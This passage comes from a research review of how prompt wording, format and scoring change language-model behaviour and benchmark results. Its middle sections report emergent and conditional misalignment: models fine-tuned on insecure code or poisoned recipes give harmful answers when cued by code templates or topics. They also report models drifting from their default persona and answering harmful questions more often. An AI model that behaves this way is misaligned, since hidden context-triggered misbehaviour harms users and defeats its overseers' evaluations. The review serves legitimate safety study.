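A pricing experiment by Gui and Toubia, which Lin describes, shows why the causal requirement matters. When they raised the price of a product from $5 to $8, the model seemed to respond as if competitors' prices and other market conditions had changed too. The simulated customers at first became more likely to buy as the price rose. Reordering the options would not have fixed this. Gui and Toubia got a plausible demand curve by telling the model what the experiment was changing, although Lin warns that this may also alter the behavior under study.

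Lin also cites evidence that a well-chosen measure can predict what a model does. Ma and colleagues tested whether models associated 5,000 neutral words with positive or negative sentiment, instead of asking the models to describe themselves. The scores correlated at above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models wrote. Lin counts TRAIT as promising too, because models with high agreeableness scores had low Dark Triad scores, as theory predicts. But Lee and colleagues calculated those correlations after telling GPT-3.5 which personality to adopt, and they suspect the instructions made the pattern stronger. Other proposed repairs include averaging over many prompts and replacing rigid scoring rules with an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers.

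### Whether models shift as people do

The main objection to the comparison with surveys is that models' answers don't shift the way people's do. Pollsters know from decades of experiments which changes to a question affect people's answers, and in which direction. If models respond to different changes, that knowledge is of little use for models. Park and colleagues noted that the order effect they found in GPT-3.5 was much larger than is typical in human subjects.

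In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether changes to survey questions affect language models' answers the way they affect people's. They built 2,578 pairs of questions from Pew surveys. In some pairs, the second version contained a change known to shift human answers, such as reversing the options, removing the middle one or adding "don't know". In others, it contained misspellings or scrambled letters, which leave human answers about the same. Seven models from the Llama 2 family and two versions of GPT-3.5 answered each question 50 times.

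No model shifted in the human direction on all five types of change that affect people, and every model shifted significantly in response to misspelled or scrambled words. People who are sure of their opinions are harder to sway, but seven of the nine models showed no link between certainty and the size of the shift. Tjuatja and colleagues also compared the Llama 2 models with versions trained on human feedback to give answers that people prefer. The trained versions responded less to the changes that affect people and more to the spelling errors. They shifted more in 23 of the 29 comparisons where both versions shifted significantly because of such errors.

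These models are now old, and the researchers compared them with general trends in earlier human studies, not with people answering the same questions. Still, the results are a good reason not to use such models as substitutes for survey respondents. They are a weaker objection to the view that measurement can be repaired, because counterbalancing works regardless of the size of a position effect or which option it favors. But the researcher has to know which feature to balance. Two options have only two orders, whereas there is no complete list of possible misspellings or paraphrases, and the lack of resemblance between models and people makes human research a poor guide to which of them will affect a model.

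Kang's July 2026 audit raises a different difficulty. It tested whether a model follows a pattern that other researchers had found in 72 sets of human data. When people answer two yes/no questions, the chance that they say yes to one and no to the other is nearly the same whichever question comes first, even if the order changes how often they say yes to each. In the Clinton and Gore poll, 22.1% of respondents gave one yes and one no in one order, and 22.5% did in the other.

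Kang put 18 pairs of questions to one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Ten pairs came from real surveys, three were copies with the names changed and five were new. Kang asked one question, then the other with the model's first answer left in the conversation, and repeated the process in reverse order. Kang recorded the probability the model gave to each option instead of collecting many answers.

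The regularity failed for 13 of the 18 pairs, but Kang does not treat this as a finding about how the model makes judgments. For 17 of the pairs, the model gave one option a probability above 99% at more than half of the points Kang measured, so there was little variation to compare with that of a human population. The same was true for seven of the eight pairs Kang tested with an instruction to answer as a survey respondent. Swapping the option labels A and B also changed whether the regularity held for four of the 13 pairs that used them.

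On one pair from a 1997 survey, the difference between the two orders was -0.56 with one assignment of letters and +0.92 with the other. The average, 0.18, does not describe the model's behavior under either assignment. Kang tested only one model and makes no claim about others, but recommends that researchers check for such near-certainty before they interpret probabilities as survey responses. In a poll, 50% support for an option means that half of the respondents chose it, but a counterbalanced average of 50% can mean that the model chose the option every time under one presentation and never under the other. Readers can see this only if the study reports the two results separately.

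## The view that dependence on context is itself the finding

A third view of prompt sensitivity treats the variation as the thing to describe, instead of as evidence against an effect or as noise to average away. It starts from cases where a model always chooses an option under one presentation and never under another, so anyone who knows the presentation can predict whether the model will choose that option. On this view, a conditional finding such as "in contexts of kind K, the model does X" would replace a general one such as "the model is conservative."

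In personality psychology, Mischel and Shoda (1995) described people by stable patterns of if-then responses. Someone might be consistently curt with superiors and patient with children, and an average of the two would describe neither behavior. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) applies this idea to AI characters that run on the same model and differ only in their written personas. A character with a skeptical persona attached conditions to its advice that another character left out, such as whether a coworker was careless or malicious. The comparison covers only two prompts, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't really test it.

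### One model, many characters

The theoretical case for this view comes from how language models work. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, discuss base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. A base model computes P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far, so its output depends on the context by construction. A developer can turn it into a chatbot by putting a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue before the user's first message. The most plausible continuation is then whatever someone fitting that description would say. The conversation adds to or overrides the description, which can change the character.

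Even then, the model does not settle on one character. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to the game of 20 questions. A person playing the game picks an object before answering questions, whereas a chatbot only makes each answer consistent with the earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits the answers equally well. (Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a model that writes hidden notes before replying could commit to an object in those notes.) Likewise, a prompt leaves open a range of characters, which narrows as the text accumulates. On this account, the question "What are the base model's politics?" has no single answer, because any answer belongs to a character that the prompt helped select.

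Most reported behavioral effects, however, concern models that developers have trained further. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that this later training refines one character, which they call the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with it. They therefore predict that training a model to give answer y to prompt x should make the Assistant more like a character who would say y in reply to x. For example, training on code with security holes that nobody requested should make the Assistant worse in other ways too, because a programmer who writes such code is probably careless or malicious. Training on the same code should do less damage if a user requested it, because the programmer is then only following instructions. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

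The role-play account explains some prompt effects better than others. Telling a model that it owns a shop clearly suggests a character to play. But when GPT-3.5 chose whichever political label came last, it was not acting like any recognizable person, and inventing "a character who prefers last options" would not explain the choice.

### How stable the default character is

If later training refines a single Assistant, a model with no assigned persona should behave similarly across many contexts. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing text. In all three models, the activations varied most along a range from fantastical roles, such as bard and ghost, to roles such as evaluator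 and consultant. The default Assistant was close to the evaluator end. Lu and colleagues compared its activations with the average for the other roles to get a scale that measures how far any reply is from the default.

They then had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near the default when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. So the model's position depended mainly on what the user had just written, as one would expect under the conditional view.

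Models were also more likely to go on to answer a harmful question the further their first reply was from the default Assistant, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The particular role mattered too, since "demon" gave more harmful answers than "angel" even though both were about equally far from the default.

There is evidence that newer models have a strong default toward reassurance. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) gave 1,280 situations from 14 kinds of Reddit discussion to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. An LLM judge classed 91.3% to 99.8% of their replies as mainly reassuring, compared with 46.2% of human replies. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the human replies came from many individuals who knew which forum they were writing for, while the models saw no forum labels. Still, a tendency that appears in over 90% of replies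 across 14 contexts is close to what people ordinarily mean by a trait.

The default can also persist when a prompt assigns a persona. *ANIMASK* (2026) compared the decisions of characters in simulated stories with those the same models made without the persona. At about 75% of decision points, the default action already fitted the persona. Some characters described their personas accurately in interviews and then made the same decision as the model without a persona. A model can therefore seem to be following a persona that has had no effect on its behavior. To show that a persona matters, researchers have to look at cases where the persona and the default call for different actions.

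### Misalignment that depends on the template

The best evidence for the conditional view comes from models whose training data researchers controlled. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on a narrow set of examples that answered programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave harmful or extreme answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result called emergent misalignment. The rate of such answers rose from 20% to 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks.

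*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, April 2026) examined whether common remedies remove this behavior or confine it to certain contexts. One remedy is to mix the insecure code with harmless conversations, and another is to train on harmless conversations afterward. A third is to change the training requests so that the user asks for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

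They tested the resulting models on eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and sampled 100 answers to each. They then asked the same questions in forms that resembled the training data. The "coding prompt" told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The "teaching prompt" presented the question as preparation for a class. The "Flask template" embedded it in the code of a web application. LLM judges decided which answers were misaligned.

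| Fine-tuning data | Model | Standard questions | Questions resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% (coding prompt) |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% (coding prompt) |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% (coding prompt) |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% (coding prompt) |
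| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% (coding prompt) |
| Insecure code requested for legitimate purposes | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% (teaching prompt) |
| Insecure code requested for legitimate purposes | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.3% (teaching prompt), 0.4% (Flask template) |

Neither the coding prompt nor the teaching prompt caused misalignment by itself. GPT-4o without the fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers to the coding prompt, and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on secure code gave almost none to the teaching prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern as the GPT models when Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless chats.

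Averaging over prompt variants would have made this effect hard to see. Suppose a researcher tested the GPT-4o model from the table's first row with ten variants, nine ordinary and one with the coding prompt. If the ordinary variants each produced 0.4% misaligned answers, the average would be 2.6%. That figure would suggest that the model is rarely misaligned, even though more than a fifth of its answers are misaligned under the coding prompt, a format that programmers might well use.

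The sensitivity was predictable from how training works. Fine-tuning adjusts a model until it assigns a high probability to the example answers. It can do this by changing the model's general tendencies or by making it behave differently when a prompt has certain features. Harmless conversations in the training data discourage a general change, because a model that had become malicious everywhere would predict them badly. They do much less to discourage a malicious tendency confined to code. When nearly all the bad examples look like code and nearly all the good ones look like chat, the model can predict the kind of answer from the format.

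Dubiński and colleagues got a similar result with a topic as the cue instead of a format. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to "hey I feel bored" but gave them 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The answers were not about recipes, so the model had learned a broader tendency than its training data showed, still tied to the same cue.

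The predictions sometimes failed, though. GPT-4o was almost unaffected by the teaching prompt, even though it had the same training data as GPT-4.1. On some individual questions, adding more insecure code to the mixture made misalignment under the coding prompt less frequent.

The least predictable results came from inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples so that the bad behavior looks requested. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With that instruction at test time, the models almost always said that their name was Hitler. Without any instruction, most of them rarely or never did. But they also gave the name in 0% to 90% of replies, depending on the training run, when told "When roleplaying, be funny!"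 They even gave it at substantial rates when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training instruction. When the researchers trained models with a different instruction, only that instruction and close paraphrases had this effect. The researchers could therefore predict that some prompts would trigger the behavior, but not always which ones.

### Answering as oneself and as a human

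Researchers rarely know so much about a model's training data. In May 2026, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, looked for a conditional pattern in 50 existing models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered 45 human questionnaires, on subjects from personality and anxiety to political values, under three prompts. A neutral prompt left open who was answering. A human-simulation prompt instructed the model to answer as a typical human and not as an AI. A third prompt instructed it to answer as itself, using whatever in its own functioning was analogous to the human experience each question described.

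When the models simulated a human, the typical variance between them was about 61% lower than under the neutral prompt. Under the third prompt, it was about 20% higher. The models therefore seem to have learned similar patterns of human answers but to differ in how they present themselves. As Plisiecki and colleagues recognize, part of the drop may occur simply because a request for a typical human invites conventional answers on any subject.

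Under the neutral prompt, a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models' questionnaire scores. It reflected, in part, how readily a model agreed with statements about feelings, bodily sensations and other inner experiences, and also whether agreeing would make the respondent look bad. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro were far apart on this dimension, even though they come from the same company. A model that scores high on an anxiety questionnaire may therefore simply be more willing than other models to describe itself as having experiences.

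That interpretation came from exploring the data, so it needed a test on new questions. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) reported one in July in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*. They divided the dimension into two scales. One covers distress, loss of control and other things that assistants learn to deny about themselves. The other covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning, which assistants learn to affirm. They wrote three versions of each scale, with no shared sentences, and gave them to 41 of the original models.

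Scores on the same scale correlated at 0.84 across the three versions. The lowest-scoring quarter of models averaged 0.19 on the distress scale (0 is full disagreement, 1 is full agreement) when answering as themselves and 0.47 when simulating a human. The highest-scoring quarter rose only from 0.54 to 0.58. Models picked for their low scores would tend to score slightly higher on any second measurement, but the scale was so reliable that chance can explain only a small part of their increase.

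Another result from the May study depended on how the items were worded. For each questionnaire item, the researchers had calculated how much more the models disagreed when answering neutrally than when simulating a human. When they repeated the calculation in July, the new values correlated with the old ones at 0.54 for items with identical wording, 0.39 for paraphrases and 0.11 for new items on the same themes. The ranking of individual items was mostly specific to the sentences used, but the overall difference between neutral and simulated-human answers also appeared with new sentences.

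The July study also compared 67 models before and after their training as assistants. Scores on the warmth scale rose in 62 of them, by 0.20 on average. The researchers had to give base models the questions in a different format, which may have contributed to the rise. All these results concern what models write about themselves. Plisiecki and colleagues point to another recent questionnaire designed for language models, whose scores were reliable but largely did not predict how the models behaved in open-ended tasks.

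### What a conditional claim must predict

A serious objection to the conditional view is that no result could ever refute it if every change in a model's answers counts as the discovery of another condition. Suppose a researcher reports that a model is liberal, and a critic finds that it picks the conservative option when the order of the options is reversed. The researcher can reply that the model is liberal when the liberal option comes last. If that fails when numbers replace the letters labeling the options, the researcher can add that the liberal option must have a letter. With enough added conditions, the claim becomes a list of prompts and the answer to each, which is just the raw data.

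The reply is that a conditional claim must predict what a model will do with new prompts of the stated kind, K. The researcher has to define K without looking at the results, then test prompts that weren't used to form the claim. Similar prompts outside K should produce the behavior less often. If the claim fails these tests, it is wrong like any other failed prediction, but if it passes, researchers can use it to predict behavior on prompts nobody has tried yet.

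Conditional misalignment passes this test reasonably well. Its condition is resemblance to the training data, so it comes from that data and not from the test results. Dubiński and colleagues tried several coding contexts besides their main coding prompt, including the Flask template and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. All of them increased misalignment in the models trained on mixtures of insecure code and chat, though the note had a smaller effect than the code templates. When they trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on bad security advice instead, the effective cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

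*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a similar prediction. Researchers trained models on stories in which human characters reacted in distinctive ways to a trigger, such as being forbidden to recommend something. When the trigger appeared in a conversation, the trained assistant behaved like the characters who most resembled an assistant. It did so even in its first reply, so it was not merely continuing a pattern from earlier in the conversation.

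Other conditional claims fail. The rule that gpt-5-mini favors the last option, for instance, holds for yes/no questions but not for its open-format answers. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" is a counterexample to any rule that defines the trigger by the prompt's meaning. A rule based on shared words might work better, but researchers would have to test it on prompts they had not used to devise it.

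Some dependences on context have no explanation to test. Suppose a model misbehaves more or less often when the invented company in a safety scenario has a different name. It is hard to say what kind of context the new name belongs to, or which other names should have the same effect. "The model does X when the company has this name" may be true, but it doesn't help us predict what the model will do with another name. Until someone finds a feature that predicts the effect, the result is better treated as unexplained variation than as a discovery about the model.

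Dubiński and colleagues knew which cues to try because they had chosen the training examples. Someone testing a commercial model usually can't inspect its training data, so they would be unlikely to think of trying a Python template or a fishing trip.

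## Whether the variation lies in the model or in the scoring

A score can change with the prompt even when the model's answer stays the same, because the scoring program may miss an answer in an unexpected form. On a questionnaire about personality or politics, it is hard to tell a changed answer from a misread one. This is easier to check on tests with right answers, where a person can read the reply and see whether it is correct. These tests have also produced the most widely quoted figures on prompt sensitivity.

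### Where the 76-point spread came from

The spread of 76 accuracy points for LLaMA-2-13B comes from the 2023 formatting study by Sclar and colleagues. The median spread in that study was only 7.5 points, with ten formats for each of 53 tasks. Their grammar builds every format from fields, such as "Passage:" and "Answer:", and each field has a name, a separator and a place for text.

Testing hundreds of formats on every question would have taken too much computation, so they also wrote a search program. It tries each format on small batches of questions and runs more batches on the formats that look most extreme, using half of its evaluations to find the best format and half to find the worst. With GPT-3.5, the program searched 320 formats and found a median spread of 6.4 points between the best and worst, with a maximum of 56.

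The medians of 7.5 and 6.4 are not directly comparable, because spread grows with the number of formats tried. If scores across formats follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the highest and the lowest is about 3.1 standard deviations for ten formats and 5.0 for a hundred. A model whose scores have a standard deviation of 2.4 points would show a spread of about 7 points with ten formats and 12 points with a hundred. GPT-3.5's scores probably varied less across formats than the two medians suggest, although a search on a limited budget can miss the true extremes.

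Format also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the result would reverse by at least 2 points under another. In 76% of those reversals, both differences were statistically significant on 1,000 questions, so a significance test on a single format does not rule out a reversal under another.

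Sclar and colleagues recommended reporting a range of scores instead of a single score. Newer software does this for wording as well as layout. *The Wording Effect* (2026) describes a tool that keeps every validated rewording of a problem and reports the worst, original and best accuracy.

Sclar and colleagues found an early sign that scoring mattered. They mostly counted an answer as correct if the model gave it a higher probability than the other valid options. When they instead required the model's text to begin with the expected answer, the spreads were even larger.

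### Correct answers that the scoring missed

*Flaw or Artifact?* tested how much of the variation would remain with better scoring. It covered four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers used GPT-4o to paraphrase the original prompts into 12 templates, without selecting those that caused trouble, and ran the templates on six tests.

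The usual way to score a multiple-choice test is to compare the probabilities the model gives to each option as the next piece of text, without considering the reply it would write. If a template makes the model likely to begin its reply with "The correct option is", the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first word are tiny, and the more likely one may be a poor guide to the option the model would have named a few words later.

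The alternative was to let the model write its answer. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under the usual method ranged across the templates from 25%, about what guessing would score, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005 and the average accuracy was 90%.

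The ranking of models became steadier too. The researchers ranked the models under each template and calculated the average correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order every time. The table gives the results for the four open models and for human annotators' check of Gemma-2-9B's answers.

| Test | Rank correlation, usual scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions always right or always wrong |
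|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

With four models, swapping two neighbors in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.8. An average of 0.92 therefore means most pairs of templates put the four in the same order. The improvement was much less complete on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. When the researchers added the three commercial models, the correlation under the judge's scoring rose to 0.90, probably because the differences between strong and weak models are large enough to persist when the template changes.

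The comparison does not completely isolate scoring, because on these three tests the two methods also elicited the answer differently. One used probabilities and the other used text. The probabilities changed with the template, so there was some variation in the model, but they were the wrong measure if the aim was to learn what answer a user would get.

An LLM judge can introduce its own errors. Its verdicts depend on its instructions, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies the effect of rephrasing them, for example by calling the judge an "expert evaluator" or just telling it to compare. The risk was smaller in *Flaw or Artifact?* because the judge was given the correct answer. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge changed the results very little, and the human annotators' verdicts closely matched the judge's.

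A judge isn't always necessary, either. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the usual scoring program checks whether two algebraic expressions are equivalent by simplifying them. Its rankings were as stable as the judge's, with a correlation of 0.96 for both. The problem in the other tests therefore came from their specific scoring rules, and better rules can fix it.

Another form of the problem is that the probability of an answer depends on how the test's author happened to phrase it. To address this, *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) had a language model paraphrase each option and used the most probable version of each when scoring. This raised the probabilities of wrong and correct options by about the same amount, so the wrong ones gained no particular advantage.

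### Changed answers behind a stable average

The human check in *Flaw or Artifact?* supports the paper's main conclusion less well than the accuracy figures do. For each test, annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, Gemma-2-9B was right under every template or wrong under every template for only 52% of the questions. For the other 48%, it was right under some templates and wrong under others.

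That is still far from random. A model guessing among four options would be right on all 12 templates or wrong on all 12 for only about 3% of questions. Across all six tests, 73% of questions met this standard.

The average accuracy stayed steady because the gains and losses roughly canceled out. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also found that models sometimes failed a paraphrase of a question they had answered correctly, and in many other cases answered the paraphrase correctly after failing the original. Some failures on reworded questions may therefore be ordinary sensitivity to wording, although researchers often take them as a sign that the model had memorized the test.

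Such changes do little harm to a benchmark that reports one overall accuracy, but they matter much more to a study that draws its conclusion from a few items, as many studies of bias and moral judgment do.

### Misspelled, padded and reworded questions

The strongest recent evidence that the variation lies in models comes from *Brittlebench*, which researchers at Meta revised in October 2026. *Flaw or Artifact?* mostly changed the instructions around a question, whereas *Brittlebench* also damaged or rewrote the question itself. Its main results cover eight models on six multiple-choice tests, with four groups of changes:

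- **Altered words:** typos, missing common words, stray spaces, and split or merged words.
- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- **Added context:** a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrase:** one of three kinds of rewording by GPT-4o.

The table shows how many percentage points each model lost to the most harmful change in each group, without worked examples in the prompt.

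| Model | Altered words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, drawn from six changes in the altered-words group and three in each of the others. Even so, altered words clearly lowered the accuracy of every model, including the two commercial ones. Under paraphrase, only GPT-5 lost a point or more among the models in the table, and Llama-3.1-8B gained about 2 to 3 points.

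Whether an altered question still means the same thing depends on the standard used. *Brittlebench* counts a change as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and the reader still has the information needed to find it. GPT-5 rated 99.8% of 2,400 altered questions as meeting this standard, and its verdicts agreed with those of human experts 94% of the time. In the few questions that failed, the loss of words such as "of" or "greater than" made a quantity ambiguous.

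But a question can keep its meaning and become harder to read. At the default setting, the program gave each word a 50% chance of a typo. A student might well score lower on an exam printed that way, but that wouldn't mean the student's knowledge wasn't real. The accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B also fell fairly steadily as the number of typos rose, as one would expect if typos simply make questions harder. Padding had more erratic effects. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.9 points with added quotation marks and gained 1.5 with extra spaces. A few quotation marks around a question do not make it harder for a person to read, so the losses from padding are better evidence of the kind of arbitrary sensitivity that could produce a false behavioral effect.

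Scoring probably accounts for some of the losses too. *Brittlebench* told models to put the letter of their answer inside a tag, and a program extracted it. A letter has no synonyms, so this avoids one of the problems in *Flaw or Artifact?*, but a model that gets the answer right can still fail to use the tag. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 10.7% when the prompt included worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks. Guessing would give 20% to 25% on questions with four or five options, so a score that low suggests many replies contained no answer the program could read.

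GPT-5's results look odd for a similar reason. It scored 74.0% on the unaltered questions, below the 75.7% of Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model. Putting spaces around punctuation lowered its score by 3.7 points, while no other model in the same setting lost more than 1.1. The drop could come from replies in the wrong format, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

*Brittlebench* also compared Claude Opus 4.5 with and without written reasoning on questions with typos, missing words or extra spaces. Reasoning reduced the loss only from 2.8 points to 2.4. In the main results, the same three changes lowered Claude's score by 4.3, 4.6 and 6.5 points. The reasoning comparison left out replies from which the program could not extract an answer, which may be why the losses were smaller. It also pooled all the questions, which gave more weight to the largest tests. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning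 throughout, so the paper provides little evidence about models that reason at length before they answer.

Some losses come from the model's output rather than the scoring. On HumanEval, where models complete short computer programs, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 37.2% to 0.9% when the prompt contained altered words. The model had copied the alterations into its code, writing "numbe r" for "number", and the code no longer ran. The logic was often sound, but a user would still have received a broken program.

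*Brittlebench* reports that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of its six open models in 63% of cases. This makes the rankings seem more fragile than they were, because one swap between two nearly equal models counts as an altered ranking. A swap between neighbors still leaves a correlation of 0.94 with the original order. The average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, which is close to a single swap, but only 0.63 for line breaks at the ends of the prompt. Those line breaks could therefore change the order substantially, while most other changes moved a model by a place or two.

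### Whether larger models are steadier

Most of the published evidence on prompt sensitivity comes from small models. Evidence on whether larger models are less sensitive is mixed, partly because researchers have measured different things.

*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compares models' responses to the same prompts written in plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer in Markdown and JSON only 16% of the time, while versions of GPT-4 gave the same answer to more than half of the questions for every pair of formats. But on HumanEval, an early version of GPT-4 solved 76% of the problems when the prompt was plain text and 22% when it was JSON. A later version, GPT-4 Turbo, solved between 83% and 87% across the formats.

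*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* concludes that size does not help. It tried 30 punctuation marks and other characters as the separator between worked examples. On a test of common sense, the spread was 40 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 29 for the 8B version. On the other two tests, however, the larger model was somewhat steadier:

| Test | Spread, Llama-3.1-8B | Spread, Llama-3.1-70B |
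|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 18.3 | 16.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29.1 | 40.0 |

In the same study, GPT-4o's MMLU score ranged from 33.0% with a question mark as the separator to 78.6% with "@", a spread of 45.6 points. The average across all 30 separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. These figures imply that the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Few people would choose it as a separator, and GPT-4o's scores with the other 29 varied much less than the full spread suggests.

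Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, covering 50 open models, in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They found that larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same family, and that models with further training on instructions were less sensitive than base models. Giving even one worked example reduced sensitivity considerably. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only some of their components, were more sensitive than models that use all of them.

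These results are about a model's internal workings, though, and not its accuracy. Qin and colleagues measured interactions, meaning the effect that words have jointly on the model's support for the correct answer. "Green" and "hand" together can mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. If v is the model's support for the answer when it can see only certain words, the interaction between the two is:

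v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither)

The researchers calculated these interactions by hiding words in every combination, then changed minor details of the template and measured how much the important interactions shifted. On a scale from 0 to 2, the shift ranged from 1.27 to 1.75 across models, so it was large even in the steadiest, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Most of the important interactions were unstable even when the final answer stayed the same.

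A model can therefore be less sensitive by this measure and still lose accuracy. Worked examples, for instance, reduced internal sensitivity in every model Qin and colleagues tested, but in *Brittlebench* they increased the accuracy Qwen3-8B lost to quotation marks from 16.5 to 27.3 points. Accuracy results are more relevant to whether a reported effect will survive a change of format. They suggest that larger models are usually steadier, with exceptions large enough that testing is still necessary.

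### Why equivalent prompts lead to different answers

Liu and Chu (2026) propose a general explanation in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns the prompt into a new list of numbers, called a hidden state. In an image classifier, the hidden states for pictures of the same kind of object tend to get closer together from layer to layer. If a language model did the same with prompts that mean the same thing, those prompts would end up with nearly the same hidden state and produce nearly the same answer.

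Liu and Chu found the opposite. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. They connect this distance to the model's answer with an approximate inequality:

|change in log-probability of the answer| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖distance between hidden states‖

The gradient describes how strongly the answer's probability responds to a small change in the hidden state. It shrank in later layers, but the distance between the two hidden states grew faster, so the limit on the right-hand side increased. Nothing in the later layers forced the two prompts toward the same answer. When the researchers set the two hidden states equal at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to the template.

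The explanation is plausible but incomplete. A high limit allows a large change in the answer but doesn't cause one. The inequality also comes from an approximation that is accurate when two states are close together, and Liu and Chu found that they are far apart. The comparison with image classifiers is also uneven. Liu and Chu rescaled all of the classifier's states to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. They did not do this for the language model, since they report a distance of 70, so some of the growth may only reflect larger numbers in later layers. Making two hidden states equal should also bring the answers closer, whatever had separated them. The largest model they tested had 4 billion parameters.

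*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* used a task in which the model must find a key in a list of examples and return the matching value. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the character that separated the examples. When the separator was a line break instead of a space, the model relied about 25% more on the entry it needed. This suggests that a poor separator makes it harder for the model to distinguish one example from the next.

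Adding a sentence that named the separator raised Llama-3.1-70B's average accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 52.2% to 77.8%, and the 8B version's from 29.9% to 57.8%. Gains on some other tests were much smaller, such as 1.5 points for the 70B model on ARC-Challenge. So part of what looked like random sensitivity was a failure to work out the structure of an ambiguous prompt.

### The strongest models of late 2026

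No published study appears to have repeated these formatting experiments on the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The newest commercial models in *Brittlebench* are Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Running the older tests on newer models might not reveal much, since a model that answers nearly every question correctly has little room to vary.

Scores can still depend heavily on how a test is run. ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model reached that score only with a special test setup.

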